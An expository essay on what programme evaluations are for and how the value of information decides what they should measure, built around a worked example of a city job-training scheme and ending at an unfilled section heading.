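# What evaluations are for, and how the value of information decides what they should measure

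## What is an evaluation, and what is a decision?

An evaluation is a process that produces information about how well a programme or system works. A programme is an organised activity with an intended result, such as a job-training scheme or a policing project. Governments, charities and companies pay for evaluations, and evaluators may run experiments, interview staff and participants, or search existing records. Tests of machines and software, including AI models, are also evaluations.

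Evaluation spread quickly through American public administration from the late 1960s. In *On Evaluating Evaluations*, Larson and Berliner (1983) complained that the field had borrowed its methods from many other fields and had no unifying theory. They proposed starting from the decisions that evaluations influence, and took their idea of a decision from Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who named the discipline of decision analysis. Decision analysis uses probabilities and stated preferences to help people choose when outcomes are uncertain.

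### A city and its job-training scheme

Suppose a city runs a training scheme for unemployed adults. The scheme costs $1 million a year, and the council has to decide whether to pay for another year. For simplicity, the scheme either works and raises the trainees' earnings by $2 million, or makes no difference and the $1 million is wasted.

The council's officers have seen similar schemes and think there is a 60% chance that this one works. That figure is their prior, the probability they give to a claim before they see new evidence. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Another year of the scheme brings a net gain of $1 million with probability 0.6 and a net loss of $1 million with probability 0.4, so its expected value is a gain of $200,000. Closing the scheme has an expected value of zero. A council that goes by expected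 value will therefore renew the scheme. Renewal is its default action, which is what it would do without an evaluation.

Now suppose the council hires evaluators, who compare the trainees' earnings with those of similar people who applied and did not get a place. When a scheme works, the evaluators find an effect 80% of the time, and when it does not work, they correctly report no effect 80% of the time. Imagine a hundred cities in this position. The scheme works in 60 of them, and the evaluators miss the effect in 12 of those. It does nothing in the other 40, and the evaluators report no effect in 32 of those. So 12 of the 44 reports of no effect come from cities where the scheme works. A council that receives such a report should lower its probability that the scheme works from 60% to about 27%.

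The new figure is the posterior, the probability after seeing the evidence, calculated with Bayes' theorem. At 27%, another year has an expected loss of about $450,000, so the council does better to close the scheme. If the evaluators had found an effect, the posterior would have been 86%, and the council would have renewed the scheme, as it already planned to.

A prior always belongs to a particular person. Rice's doctoral thesis, *The Economics of Decision Making* (1974), which Howard supervised, treats the decision-maker's prior knowledge and experience as one "state of information" and the same knowledge with new data added as another. The two states are identical if the data hold nothing useful, while perfect data put the decision-maker in the position of a clairvoyant, who knows the exact value of every uncertain quantity. Evaluations in practice fall in between, and how much one changes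 a reader's beliefs depends partly on what the reader already knew.

### Howard's definition

In 1966 Howard defined a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". The resources can be money, staff, equipment, time, or anything else that could have been put to another use.

This definition is narrower than the everyday one. Someone who says on Sunday evening that they have decided to diet has, in Howard's sense, only formed an intention. They make the decisions later, when they choose what to eat. Howard and Abbas, in their 2015 textbook *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, class the thought "I should quit this job!" as thought without action. Parnell and Bresnick (2013), in *Introduction to Decision Analysis*, apply the same test to organisations: a company decides to buy something when it signs a binding contract, and all the thinking about the purchase comes before the decision.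 Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016), in *Commitment to Action*, explain that the definition is so strict because even the best alternative has only potential value until someone acts on it. By this standard, a council that resolves in March to "support training" decides to keep its scheme only when it signs the year's contract with the training provider.

Larson and Berliner explain in a note that "irrevocable" means someone has committed at least one resource for at least the next short interval, not "for all time". After that interval, a new decision may replace the old one. GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making* compares a decision to writing a cheque and handing it over. Parnell and Bresnick point out that a company that has signed a contract can still change its mind, but it may have to pay cancellation fees. Nobody can get back the resource already used, which may be no more than a month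 of staff time.

Irrevocability comes in degrees. Howard and Abbas give examples ranging from changing films after arriving at the cinema to amputating a leg. When an important decision is highly irrevocable, they take that as a signal to analyse it carefully before acting. The city's two options differ in how easily they can be reversed. If the council renews the scheme for a year, it can still close it next year. But if it closes the scheme now, the trainers will find other jobs and the lease on the building will lapse, and starting again would cost far more than carrying on.

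Other writers define a decision differently. In philosophy, according to the PhilPapers summary of the topic, making a decision is a way of forming an intention, so the dieter really has decided and may then fail to follow through. *What is a Decision?*, a 1969 paper by Samuel Eilon, describes a process that begins with information and analysis and ends in a selection among alternatives. These definitions need not conflict, since they refer to different moments in one sequence. Howard's is practical for finding out what an evaluation accomplished, because an allocation has a date and an entry in the accounts, while a councillor's change of heart is hard to verify and may lead to nothing.

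Howard's later definition, in his 2015 textbook with Abbas, describes a decision as a choice between two or more alternatives that involves an irrevocable allocation, according to the survey *What is a decision?* (Powell, 2026). Howard and Abbas say an alternative must be wholly under the chooser's control, so a person can choose to apply for a job but cannot choose to get it. Likewise, the council can pay for training but cannot choose whether employers hire the trainees. This is why decision analysts judge a decision separately from its outcome. If the council renews on good evidence and the town's largest employer then shuts, the outcome is bad but the decision was still sound.

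### Hard cases

Howard and Abbas hold that doing nothing is always one of the alternatives in a decision. They give the example of a diner who keeps asking the waiter for a few more minutes until the kitchen closes, and so uses up the evening and goes without dinner. A council that lets its training contract roll over also spends the million, as it would if it voted to renew.

If inaction always counts as a decision, then everyone is deciding about everything at every moment, and the definition no longer separates decisions from idle time. Requiring two or more alternatives helps. So does Howard and Abbas's remark that people declare decisions, sometimes because their circumstances have changed and sometimes unprompted, rather than finding them in nature. Keeping the status quo is then a decision when somebody had another course in mind. Larson and Berliner agree that keeping the status quo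 is a decision, but they warn that it is particularly hard to trace to an evaluation. The entry in the accounts is the same whether a favourable report persuaded a council to renew or the council was going to renew anyway.

Powell, an emeritus professor at Princeton who built mathematical models of decisions, thinks the definition excludes too much. Powell's examples include a navigation app's suggested route, which may change with the traffic, and the output of a linear program (a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints), which people may never carry out. The definition also leaves out the choice of how to decide. Powell prefers to define a decision as information that we control, a definition that includes plans.

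Howard's own students give a fairly good answer to the complaint about choosing how to decide. Rice observes that designing an analysis is itself a decision problem, because computation and gathering expert judgements cost money, and someone has to settle how much of each the main decision justifies. Commissioning an evaluation is the same kind of act. If the council pays for a study that will report in the autumn, it has made a decision, because it has allocated resources. If it merely resolves to settle the matter in the autumn, it has only made what Larson and Berliner call a "decision to make a decision", which does not count as one.

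Plans, especially standing policies, are harder to fit under Howard's definition of a decision. Suppose the council adopts a rule to renew any scheme whose trainees earn at least $1,000 a year more than comparable people outside it. Adopting the rule moves no money. Each later renewal does, but by then an official is only checking a number, because all the deliberation went into the rule. (People adopt rules largely to avoid the trouble and errors of thinking afresh every time.) Read literally, Howard's definition makes the renewals the decisions and the rule only a plan. This is tolerable as long as we trace how information affects spending through the rule. An evaluation that led the council to write $1,000 instead of $500 influenced every later case in which the gain fell between the two figures. If no such case comes up, the evaluation influenced no renewal, and the definition seems right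 on this point.

Then there is the question of whose decision it is. Parnell and Bresnick assign decisions to people with the authority to make them for an organisation, but around a public programme that authority is scattered. Larson and Berliner list five kinds of decision that an evaluation may influence:

- the funder's, to continue, modify or cancel the programme;
- the staff's, to change how they run it;
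- the clients', to take part more, less or differently;
- researchers', to study a question that the evaluation raised;
- those of funders and staff elsewhere, to start, modify or end similar programmes.

Each of these decisions allocates something, even if only a trainee's mornings or a researcher's next year. Some are easier than others to connect to an evaluation. Funders often pay for an evaluation in order to decide about money, so the link is comparatively easy to see. Clients may never see the findings, and those who do may have nowhere else to go. Researchers and officials in other places usually act on many studies, and any single one adds only a little. Larson and Berliner still include these researchers and officials, because leaving them out would rule out any long-term or widespread effect. Their example is the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which predicted that Alf Landon would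 beat Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide. They suggest that the poll's largest effect was to commit survey researchers to learning about selection bias, the error that arises when the people in a sample differ systematically from the population.

A decision with many decision-makers also has no single prior. Nine councillors may hold nine different probabilities that the scheme works, and a report that changes one councillor's vote may contain nothing new for another. Howard's definition identifies the event, the signing of the contract, but does not cover how the nine states of information combine to produce it.

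### From evaluations to resources

Larson and Berliner connect evaluation to Howard's definition by an argument in four steps:

1. Evaluation produces information.
2. Information is useful only so far as it informs decisions.
3. A decision is an irrevocable allocation of resources.
4. Evaluation therefore produces information in order to help people allocate resources.

Step 1 is close to a definition, but it omits the response of staff and clients to the evaluators' presence, which Larson and Berliner ask evaluators to record. Trainers who know that someone is counting may start their classes on time, and the final report does not cause that improvement. Step 3 is Howard's stipulation about a word. Neither step bears on what makes information worth having, so the conclusion depends on step 2, and specifically on the word "only". Hardly anyone would deny the weaker premise that information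 is often useful because it informs decisions. But that premise implies only that evaluations often help people allocate resources, which is true but settles very little.

Larson and Berliner assert the stronger claim without arguing for it. People who think that knowledge is valuable in itself, or that taxpayers are entitled to know what their money bought whatever anyone does next, reject it. Larson and Berliner write in their summary that in times of fiscal constraint "there can be no other justification for program evaluation". The qualification about fiscal constraint is odd, because if information were useful only for decisions, the state of the budget would not matter. Perhaps they thought that other reasons exist but are too weak to justify an evaluation when money is short, a more modest claim that is easier to defend.

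How much step 2 requires also depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose the evaluators of the training scheme report a month after the council has signed a three-year contract that it cannot leave. If only the council's funding decision counts, the report cannot be useful until the contract ends. If everything on the list of five counts, the report may still be useful next week, because the trainers can drop a module that does nothing and a neighbouring city can copy one that works. A list this broad makes the requirement easy to meet but hard to check. Anyone who looks back at an evaluation's influence has to choose a cutoff date, as Larson and Berliner concede, and will miss every decision made after it.

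## How do evaluations for compliance, for changing a programme and for science differ?

In the late 1970s Richard Larson led a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that read 200 evaluations of American criminal justice programmes and asked whether each one's design would yield information useful beyond the programme under study. They reported in *Interim Analysis of 200 Evaluations On Criminal Justice* (Larson, Bier and colleagues, 1979) that they could answer for 187 evaluations, and that the answer was yes for 100 of those (53%).

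| Grouped by | Group | Aimed at wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that ran the evaluation | State planning agencies | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| | Abt Associates, a research firm | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| | Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a federal agency | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| | MITRE, a research organisation | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| | Miscellaneous | 35 of 65 (54%) |
| Subject | Training | 6 of 19 (32%) |
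| | Assistance, planning and resource allocation | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| | Vehicle tracking, dispatch and information systems | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| | Courts and juries | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| | Corrections | 28 of 49 (57%) |
| | Pre-trial release | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| | Relations between police and community | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| | Police logistics | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Several agencies had only two or three evaluations in the sample, too few to show a pattern. Both of the Urban Institute's evaluations aimed at wider use, and none of Rand's three did. Larson and colleagues concluded that a study's aim depended more on who ran it than on its subject, because large research organisations aimed at wider use more often than the state and federal agencies did. But the aim also seems to vary by subject, since 62% of police logistics evaluations aimed at wider use, compared with 32% of training evaluations. Some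 of that gap may be chance, as there were only 19 training evaluations.

The 53% applies to this sample and should not be generalised to the whole field. The team chose the 200 from about 1,500 abstracts, favoured the ones that looked best, and deliberately took about half from programmes that move people or equipment, such as patrol and dispatch. Three readers then each read a different third of the sample, spending about four hours per report. Because no two readers read the same report, the team could not test statistically whether they judged alike.

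Whether an evaluation's results might be useful elsewhere is only loosely related to its purpose. Other cities might use the results of a controlled experiment on patrol cars, but they might also copy a model project after reading a flattering account of it. (Readers noticed that such accounts described the programme in some detail but included little about its problems.) An audit of a police department's spending is useful only locally, as is a study that helps the same department redeploy its officers. These four studies have different readers and need different evidence. It helps to distinguish them by what somebody will do with the results: check the programme against a rule (compliance); continue, alter, expand or end it (programme change); or add to general knowledge (science).

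Suppose the city's job-training scheme has 500 trainees a year and the council sets aside $60,000 to evaluate it. That is 6% of the scheme's cost, which seems ordinary, although only eight of the 200 reports gave the evaluation's share of the programme budget. Those shares ranged from 1% to 12%. How the council should spend the $60,000 depends on the evaluation's purpose.

### Compliance

Funders, legislators and their auditors, who answer for public money, ask for compliance evaluations. Patton (2008) lists their typical questions in *Intended Uses of Findings*, a chapter of a textbook on using evaluations. Did the money go where the funder intended? Are the staff qualified? Did the programme admit only eligible people, and did it follow the approved plan? The rule usually sets the date of the evaluation, for example the end of each contract year, and the evaluation covers what has already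 happened.

Suppose the city's contract requires the training provider to deliver 200 hours of teaching and to keep ineligible trainees below 5%. The $60,000 pays auditors to draw 150 of the 500 trainees' files at random, check them against benefit records, visit classes unannounced and trace the payments. If a fifth of the sampled trainees are ineligible, the auditors can be fairly confident that the true share is between 15% and 25%, far above the limit. They are checking whether the provider kept to the contract, so they don't need to know what happened to people outside the scheme.

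The provider may lose the contract and may contest the finding in court, so the evidence has to withstand hostile scrutiny, which registers and bank records do better than impressions. Patton argues that an accountability system needs some separation between the people who do the work and the people who measure it, or at least an independent way to verify the figures.

Compliance evaluations can go beyond checking paperwork. Patton recounts an audit of a Kansas home-insulation programme. The auditors visited one home where workers had fitted 14 storm windows, although the siding had rotted so badly that one could see through the house. The supervisor who measured the windows was afraid of heights, so guessed the size of upstairs windows from the ground and ordered replacements for any that did not fit. The programme had nearly 200 spare windows in stock. It had bought windows at inflated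 prices from a company secretly owned by a programme employee, and about 20% of the people it helped were not eligible.

A programme fails a compliance evaluation if it breaks the rule, however well its clients do. The evaluation itself fails if it misses a breach or alleges one that did not occur. If a programme passes every check but teaches nobody anything, the evaluation has still done its job. Two evaluation specialists whom Patton cites think this makes compliance evidence a poor basis for spending decisions. Burt Perrin objects that an indicator alone does not explain why results are at a certain level. Patricia Rogers adds that a funder cannot tell from a missed target whether to cut the budget as a penalty, raise it so that the programme can improve, or close the programme.

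### Changing the programme

An evaluation meant to change a programme is for the people who can change it, and they do not all need the same facts. In *Linking Program Evaluation to Policy and Management Information Needs* (1984), Eleanor Chelimsky, then director of programme evaluation at the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of police patrols. A congressional committee that oversees a crime programme may need only the crime rate in each state. A manager who wants to know why patrols have failed in shopping malls, and where they would work better, needs crime figures broken down by place, season, time of day, type of crime and type of offender.

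Evaluators draw a related distinction between formative and summative evaluation, terms that Michael Scriven introduced in 1967 in a discussion of school curricula. A formative evaluation looks for ways to improve a programme, usually for the staff who run it. A summative evaluation reaches an overall verdict, usually for an outsider deciding whether to keep funding it. Patton quotes Robert Stake's example of a soup, in which the cook's tasting is formative and the guests' tasting is summative. Scriven insists that the label depends on how people use the evaluation, so the same study can be both. If evaluators find that the city's scheme raises earnings only for people under 30, the trainers can use the finding to redesign the classes for older trainees, and the council can take it as a reason to close the scheme.

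For the council, the evaluators compare trainees with unsuccessful applicants, as before, and get the right answer 80% of the time. How many people would that take? The $2 million that a working scheme adds to earnings comes to $4,000 for each of the 500 trainees. Suppose earnings vary from person to person with a standard deviation of $20,000. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

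n = 2 × (a + b)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

Here a sets how often the study reports an effect that does not exist, and b sets how often it misses a real one. A one-sided error rate of 20% corresponds to 0.84, so n = 2 × (0.84 + 0.84)² × 5², or about 140. If it costs $75 to trace one person's earnings, tracing 280 people costs $21,000. The remaining $39,000 can pay for somebody to sit in on classes, record which modules people stop attending, and interview those who left. The trainers can use that material while the course is still running, even if the council never reads it.

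An evaluation that errs 20% of the time in each direction may be good enough here. The council stands to gain or lose the same million, so it should renew whenever the probability that the scheme works is above 50%. A favourable report already raises that probability to 86%, and more certainty in the same direction would not change the council's choice. Chelimsky's more general advice is to make an evaluation as conclusive as its main user needs. A large and expensive study is reasonable when that user must have the most conclusive information possible. A user who is preparing to negotiate, or who wants some general information in a field where little exists, can manage with less.

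The deadline is strict, though, because the report has to arrive before the council signs the year's contract. Larson and colleagues could establish the timing of 180 evaluations, and 53 of them (29%) took place after the programme had ended. Such an evaluation may help the designers of the next programme, but it comes too late to change the one it examined.

An evaluation of this kind can also fail by offering its readers the wrong choices. In the 1970s Hawaii's education department hired evaluators to study a scheme in which three teachers shared two classes of young children. The evaluators split into two teams by coin toss, one to make the best case for keeping the scheme and the other to make the best case for ending it. Patton, who advised on the fieldwork, recalls that many of the people they met instead wanted advice on how to make the scheme cheaper and better. One policymaker said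 that ending it was out of the question. Two of the evaluators later wrote that half-way measures would probably have made more sense than a choice between saving the scheme and scrapping it. The evaluation kept to its original question, and the state then eliminated the scheme.

Patton takes the scheme's elimination as the most important evidence that the evaluators asked the right question. It shows that closure was a real option, and most of the officials who commissioned the work said in a survey that they got the information they wanted. But it cannot show that closure was the best option, because the evaluation did not set out to compare it with a cheaper version of the scheme. The project's director defended the narrow question by arguing that suggestions for improvement would have muddled the decision. That may be true, but the narrow question may also have led to the closure of a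 scheme that only needed trimming.

### Science

A scientific evaluation uses one programme, or several, to learn something that holds elsewhere. For the training scheme, the question is whether such training raises the earnings of unemployed adults, for which adults, and how. Researchers, national funders and planners designing schemes for other cities ask such questions, and they rarely have a single deadline for the answer. Chelimsky observes that if evaluation existed only to improve knowledge, its success could be measured entirely by how far it advanced understanding. A study with that aim can succeed without a particular user, although people dispute whether it would be worth paying for.

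Researchers need a better comparison than the one that satisfied the council. Applicants who fail to get a place may differ from the trainees in ways that no record captures, such as how hard they tried. The standard remedy is to allocate places by lottery, so that only chance separates the two groups at the start. Researchers also need measures that other studies have used, and a record of what the trainers actually taught, without which nobody could repeat the scheme or explain its effect.

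By convention, many researchers accept a finding only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the programme does nothing. This standard replaces the first 0.84 in the formula with 1.96, which raises n to about 390 in each group, nearly three times as many people as the council needed for the same scheme and effect. Tracing 780 people at $75 each costs $58,500, which uses almost the whole budget and leaves nothing for class visits or an audit.

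Evaluations that don't meet this standard can mislead on a large scale. Scared Straight programmes tried to deter young people from crime by frightening them with what prison is like. Patton summarises a review by Robert Boruch and Anthony Petrosino, which found that most of the many evaluations of these programmes concluded that they reduced delinquency, but that most of the evaluations were badly designed. In the randomised trials, the reviewers found no discernible benefit, and in some cases participants became more likely to commit crimes.

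Even a sound study of one programme may be a poor guide to others. In the late 1980s the Packard Foundation paid for a trial project in California's Salinas Valley that sent staff to teach parents of young children about child development at home. The research firm SRI International evaluated it and reported strong benefits on almost every measure, so the foundation paid for a full programme and a larger randomised evaluation. By 1998, as results came in from other home-visiting experiments, the pattern was mixed or insignificant effects. Participants who received the full service showed small gains on a few measures, and the enrolled families as a whole showed very few. Patton adds that models with better-trained visitors and more intensive services do work consistently. The first evaluation gave the foundation a reasonable basis for its next grant, but no evaluation of a single site could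 have established whether home visiting works in general.

The readers judged the 200 criminal justice evaluations against a scientific standard, which was whether the outcomes could be attributed directly to the programme's activities. Of the 155 evaluations they could judge, 44 met it. The others most often failed because they had no adequate control. A hundred of the 200 evaluations had aimed at wider use, so even if all 44 were among them, more than half of the studies meant to inform people elsewhere gave no secure finding about what the programme had caused. Larson and colleagues had picked the better reports, so typical evaluations may have done worse.

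Researchers fail when a study ends without a clear answer, or with a wrong one that other people believe. If a well-run trial finds that training has no effect, the researchers still have a result, although the provider has failed and the council may feel that it has too. Individual studies also matter less to science than to a council. Patton rates the stakes of knowledge-generating evaluation as moderate to low, because knowledge builds up gradually and no single study carries great weight.

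### Other ways to divide the field

Other writers classify evaluations differently. An earlier edition of Patton's textbook named judging a programme, improving it and generating knowledge as the three main purposes. The 2008 edition adds accountability, monitoring and development. In this section's terms, accountability includes compliance, judgement and improvement are both part of programme change, and generating knowledge is the scientific purpose. Patton used to treat accountability as a form of judgement, but separated the two partly because Rogers pointed out that a missed target does not settle whether a programme should continue.

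Monitoring and development are two more purposes worth distinguishing. Monitoring is the routine collection of figures that a manager watches for signs of trouble. In one school system, teachers and administrators tracked attendance daily so they could intervene before a pupil's absences became chronic. Funders often want the same indicators, but Patton warns that the two uses often conflict, because managers need detail about their own operation and outsiders want a broad picture. Developmental evaluation is for programmes whose leaders expect to keep adapting them indefinitely to new circumstances. Neither "formative" nor "summative" describes what these leaders want, because they are not perfecting a model for somebody to judge later.

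Chelimsky classifies evaluations by the government work they can serve. They can inform policy formulation, when officials consider whether a new programme is needed; policy execution, when managers run it; or accountability, when somebody asks whether it has made a difference and should continue. Any list of purposes that starts with an existing programme omits policy formulation. Before the city had a training scheme to audit or improve, it could have commissioned a review of how earlier schemes had fared.

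Chelimsky and Patton also use "accountability" differently. Chelimsky uses it for evidence about a programme's outcomes and its effect on the problem, and classes checks on whether the programme follows policy as "execution". Patton classes those checks as accountability. A politician who demands accountability from the training scheme could therefore want either the audit of 150 files or the comparison of earnings, and an evaluator who does not ask which may spend the $60,000 on the wrong one.

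### When the purposes conflict

Councils seldom have money for three evaluations, so they tend to commission one study for all three purposes. Problems often start when staff withhold information from the evaluators. For example, a trainer might notice that half the class stops listening after lunch. A formative evaluator needs to know this, but it is also evidence against renewing the contract that pays the trainer's wages. A trainer who expects the council to see it has good reason to keep quiet.

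Something like this happened at the Saturn School, an experimental school in Saint Paul, Minnesota. The plan was for three years of formative evaluation and then two years of summative evaluation. The formative report, meant for internal use, described problems with the school's methods and lower test scores than hoped. Newspapers got hold of it. District officials felt they had to act, so they replaced staff and imposed changes long before the five years were up. According to Patton, many people who had spoken openly felt betrayed.

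Staff can also protect themselves before an evaluation begins. Larson and colleagues found that many programmes had only vague goals. They suggested, among other reasons, that administrators may leave goals unclear so that nobody can deliver an unequivocal verdict of failure, but conceded that such motives are hard to prove. Staff have a clear enough incentive to protect themselves, but its size is unknown. The Saturn School is a single case, and it shows what staff felt after a leak without measuring how much less they told the next evaluator.

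People tend to respond differently to figures that carry penalties or rewards. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more a society uses an indicator for important decisions, the more likely someone is to corrupt it, which is now known as Campbell's law. Patton repeats two anecdotes from Burt Perrin. Polish factories whose managers had to meet targets in tons of furniture came to make the heaviest furniture in the world. In China, the officials who counted the fish catch were also responsible for increasing it, and they exaggerated the count. The anecdotes illustrate two ways of corrupting an indicator, since the Polish managers really did produce what the target rewarded while the Chinese officials changed only the record.

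The training provider could do either. If the council pays for each trainee who finds work within a month, the provider can enrol people who would have found work anyway. This raises the placement rate even though the scheme's effect on earnings may fall. An audit finds nothing because nobody has broken a rule. The scientific study also suffers, because the scheme now serves different people from those it set out to help. One evaluation in the criminal justice sample used a measure open to this kind of abuse. The programme aimed to reduce police brutality, and the evaluators tracked arrests for interfering with an officer. Officers could have lowered that number by recording a different charge.

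An experiment works best when the programme stays the same, so evaluating for science can conflict with improving the programme. If the trainers learn midway through a trial that one module is useless and drop it, the researchers end up with the average effect of two different courses. If they keep it until the trial ends, several hundred people sit through lessons that the staff know to be worthless. Larson and colleagues asked whether each evaluation's design was flexible enough to cope with policy changes or unexpected results. Of the 108 evaluations where the question applied and they could tell, 59 were too rigid. In one study of court scheduling, the difficulties of changing to a new system lasted through the trial period, and the evaluators reached no conclusion about whether the new system was better.

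Some evaluation designs still work when part of the plan fails. In an evaluation of pre-trial release, staff did not carry out the random selection properly, and the study remained usable only because the evaluators had planned several other comparison groups. The readers also recommended open-ended interview questions, which can pick up unexpected results, and longer trials where a programme starts late. But flexibility can go too far, as when the evaluators of one training programme kept regrouping their data until they obtained a statistically significant result. Fixing the analysis in advance makes the error rate credible, though the researcher gives up some chances to learn from surprises.

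Pressure to change a study's purpose can also come from its funders. A national foundation hired a team to look for general lessons across some 30 community health projects, each with its own evaluator. During site visits, the projects asked the team for advice on how to improve. As the final report approached, the foundation's trustees asked for a monitoring system and for a verdict on the whole field of work to help them decide what to fund next. Patton tells this as a warning, and recommends that evaluators and users agree on one priority for each stage of an evaluation, even if the evaluation as a whole serves several purposes.

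### The case for combining them

Still, separate studies for each purpose would waste a lot of money, because the underlying data overlap. An auditor can use the training scheme's attendance register to check that the provider delivered 200 hours, a trainer can use it to see which module drives people away, and a researcher can use it to estimate how much training each person received. Chelimsky notes that nearly every user can benefit from evidence about a programme's effectiveness or its clients' satisfaction, though they will want different amounts of detail. A study of how the programme operates can also explain the findings of a study of its effects. If the scheme fails to raise earnings, the council can't tell from an earnings comparison alone whether the training does not work or the trainers did not turn up.

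Secondary readers of a shared study may mistake what kind of evidence it provides. Chelimsky gives the example of a survey of practitioners' opinions, done for the head of an agency, that the press then treats as evidence of effectiveness. An explicit statement of the study's aims and limits is an easy precaution, although a newspaper may ignore it.

Another way to combine purposes is to pursue them one after the other. Saint Paul did this successfully with a centre that used computers to teach adults to read. The three-year project had $1.3 million, and the evaluation cost $70,300, a little over 5% of that. For the first 16 months, an evaluator on the centre's staff used learners' comments and records of their progress to help decide how the centre should work. Two social scientists from the University of Minnesota then did the summative evaluation. They first checked that the centre was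 running as its staff described, then tested participants and a control group before and after.

The participants improved significantly in reading and mathematics and the control group did not. On average, learners advanced one grade level for every 52.5 hours of computer instruction, although individual progress varied enormously. The report came out six months before the money ran out, and the school district made the centre permanent. Patton presents this as a model of useful evaluation. It is a favourable case, since nobody had to defend a failing programme. But others can copy the way it divided the work between evaluators. The one who helped the staff was not one of the two who judged the centre for the funders.

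American federal agencies may be moving towards a combined approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *If We’ve Learned Anything It is that Learning Agendas Bring Evidence* describes a requirement that agencies specify their evaluation questions and the information they will collect. It suggests that this precision could improve accountability and support continuous learning. *What’s Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking*, from the same organisation, urges officials to stop thinking of evaluation as an external judgement and to build evidence collection into programmes from the start. Clear plans would help with some of the problems above, such as studies that arrive too late. They would do less to encourage candour, because a trainer whose job depends on the result still faces an external judgement, even if officials stop thinking of it that way.

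Rogers, whose criticism of accountability systems Patton endorses, argues for "smart accountability". Under this approach, a funder rewards managers who try something difficult, carry it out competently and report honestly that it did not work, and discourages managers from setting themselves easy targets. A provider who admitted in March that a module was useless would then have evidence of good management to show the council. But the council would have to distinguish a competent failure from an ordinary one, and most of the evidence for that comes from the people it is judging.

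Independent data can reduce this dependence. The council could take earnings from tax records, which the provider cannot alter, and use them for both the renewal decision and the research. It could send auditors to check a small random sample of files. It could also let the trainers choose their own evaluator for the classes and keep the interview notes. But the $60,000 would then be split among these tasks, so each purpose would be served less well than by a study devoted to it. For example, an earnings comparison with 140 people in each group would be enough for the council, but the researchers would still need results from other cities.

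## How is the value of an evaluation calculated?

The earnings comparison would cost the council about $21,000. To decide whether to buy it, the council can estimate its average result if it chooses after reading the comparison, then subtract its average result if it makes the best choice it can without the comparison. The difference is the value of information. A council that goes by expected value should pay at most that amount.

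In the earlier example of a hundred cities, 44 councils close their schemes after a report of no effect. Closing saves $1 million in each of the 32 cities where the scheme was useless, and loses a net gain of $1 million in each of the 12 where it was working. The hundred councils are $20 million better off in total, so the report is worth $200,000 to each, more than nine times its price.

The other 56 councils renew as planned, so the gain comes entirely from the cities where the council changed course.

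The $200,000 is the value of sample information, which is what one particular imperfect study is worth, given its size and error rates. The value of perfect information is what it would be worth to learn the truth with certainty. Infallible evaluators would lead 40 councils to close useless schemes and no council to close a working one, so they would be worth $400,000 to each city. No study of whether the scheme works can be worth more than that, however large it is. In a 1966 paper on a company's bid for a contract, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard compares the clairvoyant, who could supply perfect information, to a Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers measure real ones. The value of perfect information is a useful limit in practice because a council can calculate it without knowing any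 error rates, and can then turn down an evaluation that would cost more without looking at its design.

In symbols, for possible findings e and possible actions a:

value of information = Σ P(e) × max E(a | e) − max E(a)

E(a) is the expected result of action a given what we know now, and E(a | e) is its expected result after we find e. In both cases, "max" selects the best action. The sum weights the best expected result after each finding by the probability of that finding.

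### Why free information cannot hurt

In 12 of the hundred cities, a misleading report led the council to close a working scheme. Even so, a single rational chooser can never expect to do worse, on average, by looking at free information before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, and Skyrms sets it out in a few lines in *The Value of Knowledge*. The council's figures show how it works. Each entry below is the probability of a finding multiplied by the expected result of an action after that finding.

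| Finding | Renew | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Effect found | +$400,000 | $0 |
| No effect found | −$200,000 | $0 |
| Total | +$200,000 | $0 |

If the council ignores the report, it has to choose a whole column, and the better one comes to $200,000. Reading the report lets it choose the best entry in each row, which gives $400,000 from the top row and nothing from the bottom one. Choosing row by row can never produce less than the best column, because the council can still choose the same column in every row. This holds for any number of findings and actions.

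The two methods give the same total when one action is best in every row. Suppose a councillor begins 90% sure that the scheme works. A report of no effect lowers that probability only to about 69%, and renewal still has a positive expected value. The councillor would vote to renew whatever the report found, so the report is worth nothing to this councillor, although a colleague who began at 60% should value it at $200,000. Skyrms shows that free information has no value only when the same action is best whatever the study finds, or when the chooser already knows what it will find.

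Good's proof assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change the options or the thing under study, as lighting a match to test it would. It also assumes that the chooser expects to update by Bayes' theorem and then take the best action. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that better data can do harm when the people using them choose in other ways. Within these conditions, the result is quite general. Skyrms describes how the philosopher Paul Graves extended it to evidence that, like most evaluations, shifts a person's probabilities without making anything certain.

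Frank Ramsey wrote a version of the proof before Good did, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note from the 1920s that went unpublished for decades. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in an article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The guarantee holds only on average. In Howard's bidding example, learning its costs in advance raises the company's expected profit but has a 7 in 32 chance of lowering its actual profit.

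The American statistician David Blackwell proved a broader theorem in the early 1950s about choosing between studies. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, if one study's findings are a noisier version of another's, every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the less noisy study, whatever their prior and stakes. Suppose a clerk reverses one report in ten at random. A study that was right 80% of the time is now right 74% of the time, and no council has any reason to prefer the clerk's copy. A blank report is the noisiest possible version of any study, so the theorem implies that new information never has negative value. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives its own short proof of this result and describes it as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem.

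The theorem also holds in reverse. If neither study is a noisier version of the other, some decision-makers will do better with one and some with the other. Suppose one firm of evaluators identifies 90% of working schemes but only 60% of useless ones, while a rival identifies 60% of working schemes and 90% of useless ones. For a council that starts out thinking the scheme is 60% likely to work, the first firm's report is worth $180,000 and the rival's $120,000. For a council that starts at 40%, and would therefore close the scheme by default, the first firm's report is worth $120,000 and the rival's $180,000.

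### Buying a used car

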